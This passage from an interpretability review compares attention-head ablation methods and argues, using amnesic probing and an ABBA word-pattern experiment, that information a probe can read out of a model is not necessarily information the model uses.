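| Zhang and colleagues | Norms of head outputs | Removal | Random or redundant heads, outermost layers excluded |
| Bouchaffra | Positions each head attends to most | Removal of an equal share from every layer | Random heads at the same rates |
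| Qin and colleagues | Head outputs with image or text masked | Rescaling of image and text values | Unmodified models and other correction methods |

### Information that can be read but isn't used

Qin and colleagues warn that a head can contain rich information but have negligible influence on the output. Before classifying heads, they replace each one's output with noise and discard any head whose effect is more than three standard deviations below its layer's average. This filter can still keep heads with negligible influence. The effect can't be negative, so the filter discards no heads in a layer where the standard deviation is more than a third of the average. The test also measures the change in the layer's own output, which may not carry through later layers.

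Researchers who use probes gave the same warning much earlier. Amnesic probing, introduced in 2020, tests whether a model uses a property by erasing it from the activations. The experimenter trains a linear probe to read the property, removes the direction the probe uses, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance. If the model's predictions hardly change, it wasn't relying on the linearly readable form of the property. The original experiments showed that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much a model depended on what the probe could read.

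The 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-9B supports a milder version of that conclusion, because the features that matched only the truthfulness probe had a weak effect rather than none. The warning also applies to information-flow scores, since Venkatesh and colleagues estimate M-information flow from the accuracy of probes.

One result in the reasoning study by Zhang and colleagues needs this kind of test. They gave models word sequences that follow a pattern such as ABBA, like "cat dog dog cat" or "oil pig pig oil". They trained probes on one set of words to identify the pattern from what each layer adds to the residual stream, then tested the probes on a set with no words in common. The probes did best in the middle layers, where the last word also became harder to identify. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these layers turn words into reusable rules.

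The probes show that the rule is readable there in a form that doesn't depend on the words. Removing whole layers removed everything those layers had written, so the damage can't be attributed to the loss of the rule. An amnesic version of the experiment would erase only the directions that identify the pattern, then test whether the model still answers "oil" when given two complete ABBA examples followed by "oil pig pig". Erasing the same number of random directions would be the control.
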